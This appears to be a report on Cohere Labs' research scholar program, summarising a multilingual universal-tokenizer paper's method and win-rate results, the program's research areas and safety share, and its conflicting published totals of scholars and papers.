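Abagyan and colleagues report that training one of their models took 11 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1,400 chip-hours. A person with a single H100 would have needed almost two months per model, and the main comparison required six models. Few universities could offer a beginner that much computing, so access to it may be the most valuable thing the program provides after the mentors.

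### A scholar's paper from question to result

Cohere Labs listed Diana Abagyan, the tokenizer paper's first author, as a research scholar among the speakers at its Connect conference. The paper starts from a practical problem. Most people who want a language model for, say, Kazakh cannot afford to train one from scratch, so they adapt an existing model. If that model's tokenizer does not cover Kazakh, it tends to break words into many fragments, which makes the model slower, more expensive to use and harder to adapt.

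The researchers asked whether they could prevent this with few extra resources by training the tokenizer on many more languages at the start, even if the model would mostly learn from a few. They worried that the extra languages would take up space in the tokenizer's vocabulary and make the model worse at its main languages.

They divided 62 languages into three groups: European, Asian, and Middle Eastern and Indic. For each group they trained two models with 3.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. One model had a tokenizer trained only on that group's languages, and the other had a "universal" tokenizer trained on all 62. Both tokenizers had a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, which the universal one shared among more languages.

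Next they trained each model on another 10.5 billion tokens that included the languages outside its group. They then gave the models translated test prompts and used another model, Cohere's Command A, to compare each answer with a reference answer. The win rate is how often Command A rated the trained model's answer better than the reference.

| Model's main languages | New languages, group tokenizer | New languages, universal tokenizer | Main languages, group tokenizer | Main languages, universal tokenizer |
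|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 17.6% | 37.4% | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Asian | 11.7% | 29.5% | 41.7% | 41.8% |
| Middle Eastern and Indic | 22.8% | 41.8% | 39.7% | 40.2% |

The universal tokenizer raised the win rate on new languages by about 19 percentage points on average, with almost no loss on the main ones. It also made adaptation more than eight times faster, by the researchers' measure. When they trained the models only on the new languages, the average gain was 14.6 points.

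They also tried seven languages, including Kazakh and Sinhala, that neither tokenizer covered. The gain there was at most five points. This is still useful, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from having the particular language in the tokenizer, so developers would need to guess which languages people will want.

The universal tokenizer helped significantly even when the researchers removed the new languages from the models' original training data. They ran this check because, in the main comparison, they had shifted 5% of the training mix from English to those languages for the models with the universal tokenizer, so some of the gain could have come from the data rather than the tokenizer.

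A smaller concern is that the judge, a Cohere model, may favor answers that resemble its own. But it scored both sets of models, so this is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A more serious limit is that the models have only 3.3 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. The gain might shrink in a model with more capacity to learn a new language late. Before the extra training, the Middle Eastern and Indic model also scored slightly lower on a reading test with the universal tokenizer (36.5%, compared with 38.1%). Even so, the case for the universal tokenizer is strong, because the gains are large and adopting it takes few extra resources for anyone already training a model.

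The paper has nine authors, four of whom worked for Cohere outside the lab, which is a lot of help for a newcomer's project. Some of the training data was proprietary, so an outsider could not repeat the work exactly. Abagyan's paper appeared in 2026, the year after the preprint, in the proceedings of ACL, one of the main conferences on language processing.

### Research areas and the share on safety

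Most projects concern language models, though the lab's descriptions change slightly from year to year. For the 2025 cohort, Cohere listed efficiency, generalization (how well a model handles material unlike its training data), responsible AI and data quality. One version of the 2026 listing has almost the same areas, but another lists efficiency, multilingual work and safety. The draft page describes the lab's focus as multilingual and multimodal models, efficiency, inference (running a trained model) and social impact, but does not mention safety by name.

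The lab has not published the share of scholar projects that are on safety. The papers on its program page give only a rough guide, because there are few of them and the lab chose which to show. In August 2025 the page showed seven scholar papers, of which only *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* was mainly about reducing harm. It compares ways of training a model to avoid both harms recognized everywhere and harms specific to a language or culture. A copy of the page from June 2026 shows eight papers, two of them on harm or toxicity.

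The safety work is mostly about what models say. Pozzobon led one paper on reducing toxic text and another on the problems with using companies' closed tools to measure toxicity. Dang worked on alignment, meaning training models to act on human values, and led a paper on teaching models people's preferences in many languages. None of the displayed papers is mainly about models that deceive their developers or resist control. Someone who wants to work only on those risks would probably do better to apply elsewhere, since the lab chooses the projects and may not have a suitable one.

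### Two sets of totals

Cohere Labs has published conflicting totals for its first three cohorts. The August 2025 copy of the program page gives 21 scholars from nine countries and 25 published papers. The June 2026 copy gives 18 countries and 14 papers.

The number of published papers should not fall, so the later copy may contain older text. It shows no papers from 2025, which fits that explanation. But older text would not explain the different country counts, because both copies cover the same three cohorts. The lab may have counted nationalities in one copy and places of residence in the other, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

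The scholars produced more than one paper each on average if the total is 25, but two for every three people if it is 14. Neither average means much without knowing which papers the lab counted. Marion and Pozzobon both co-wrote the data-pruning paper, for example, and Dang was an author on Aya 23, one of the lab's model releases. The two copies are not evidence that the scholars' output or the range of countries has risen or fallen.
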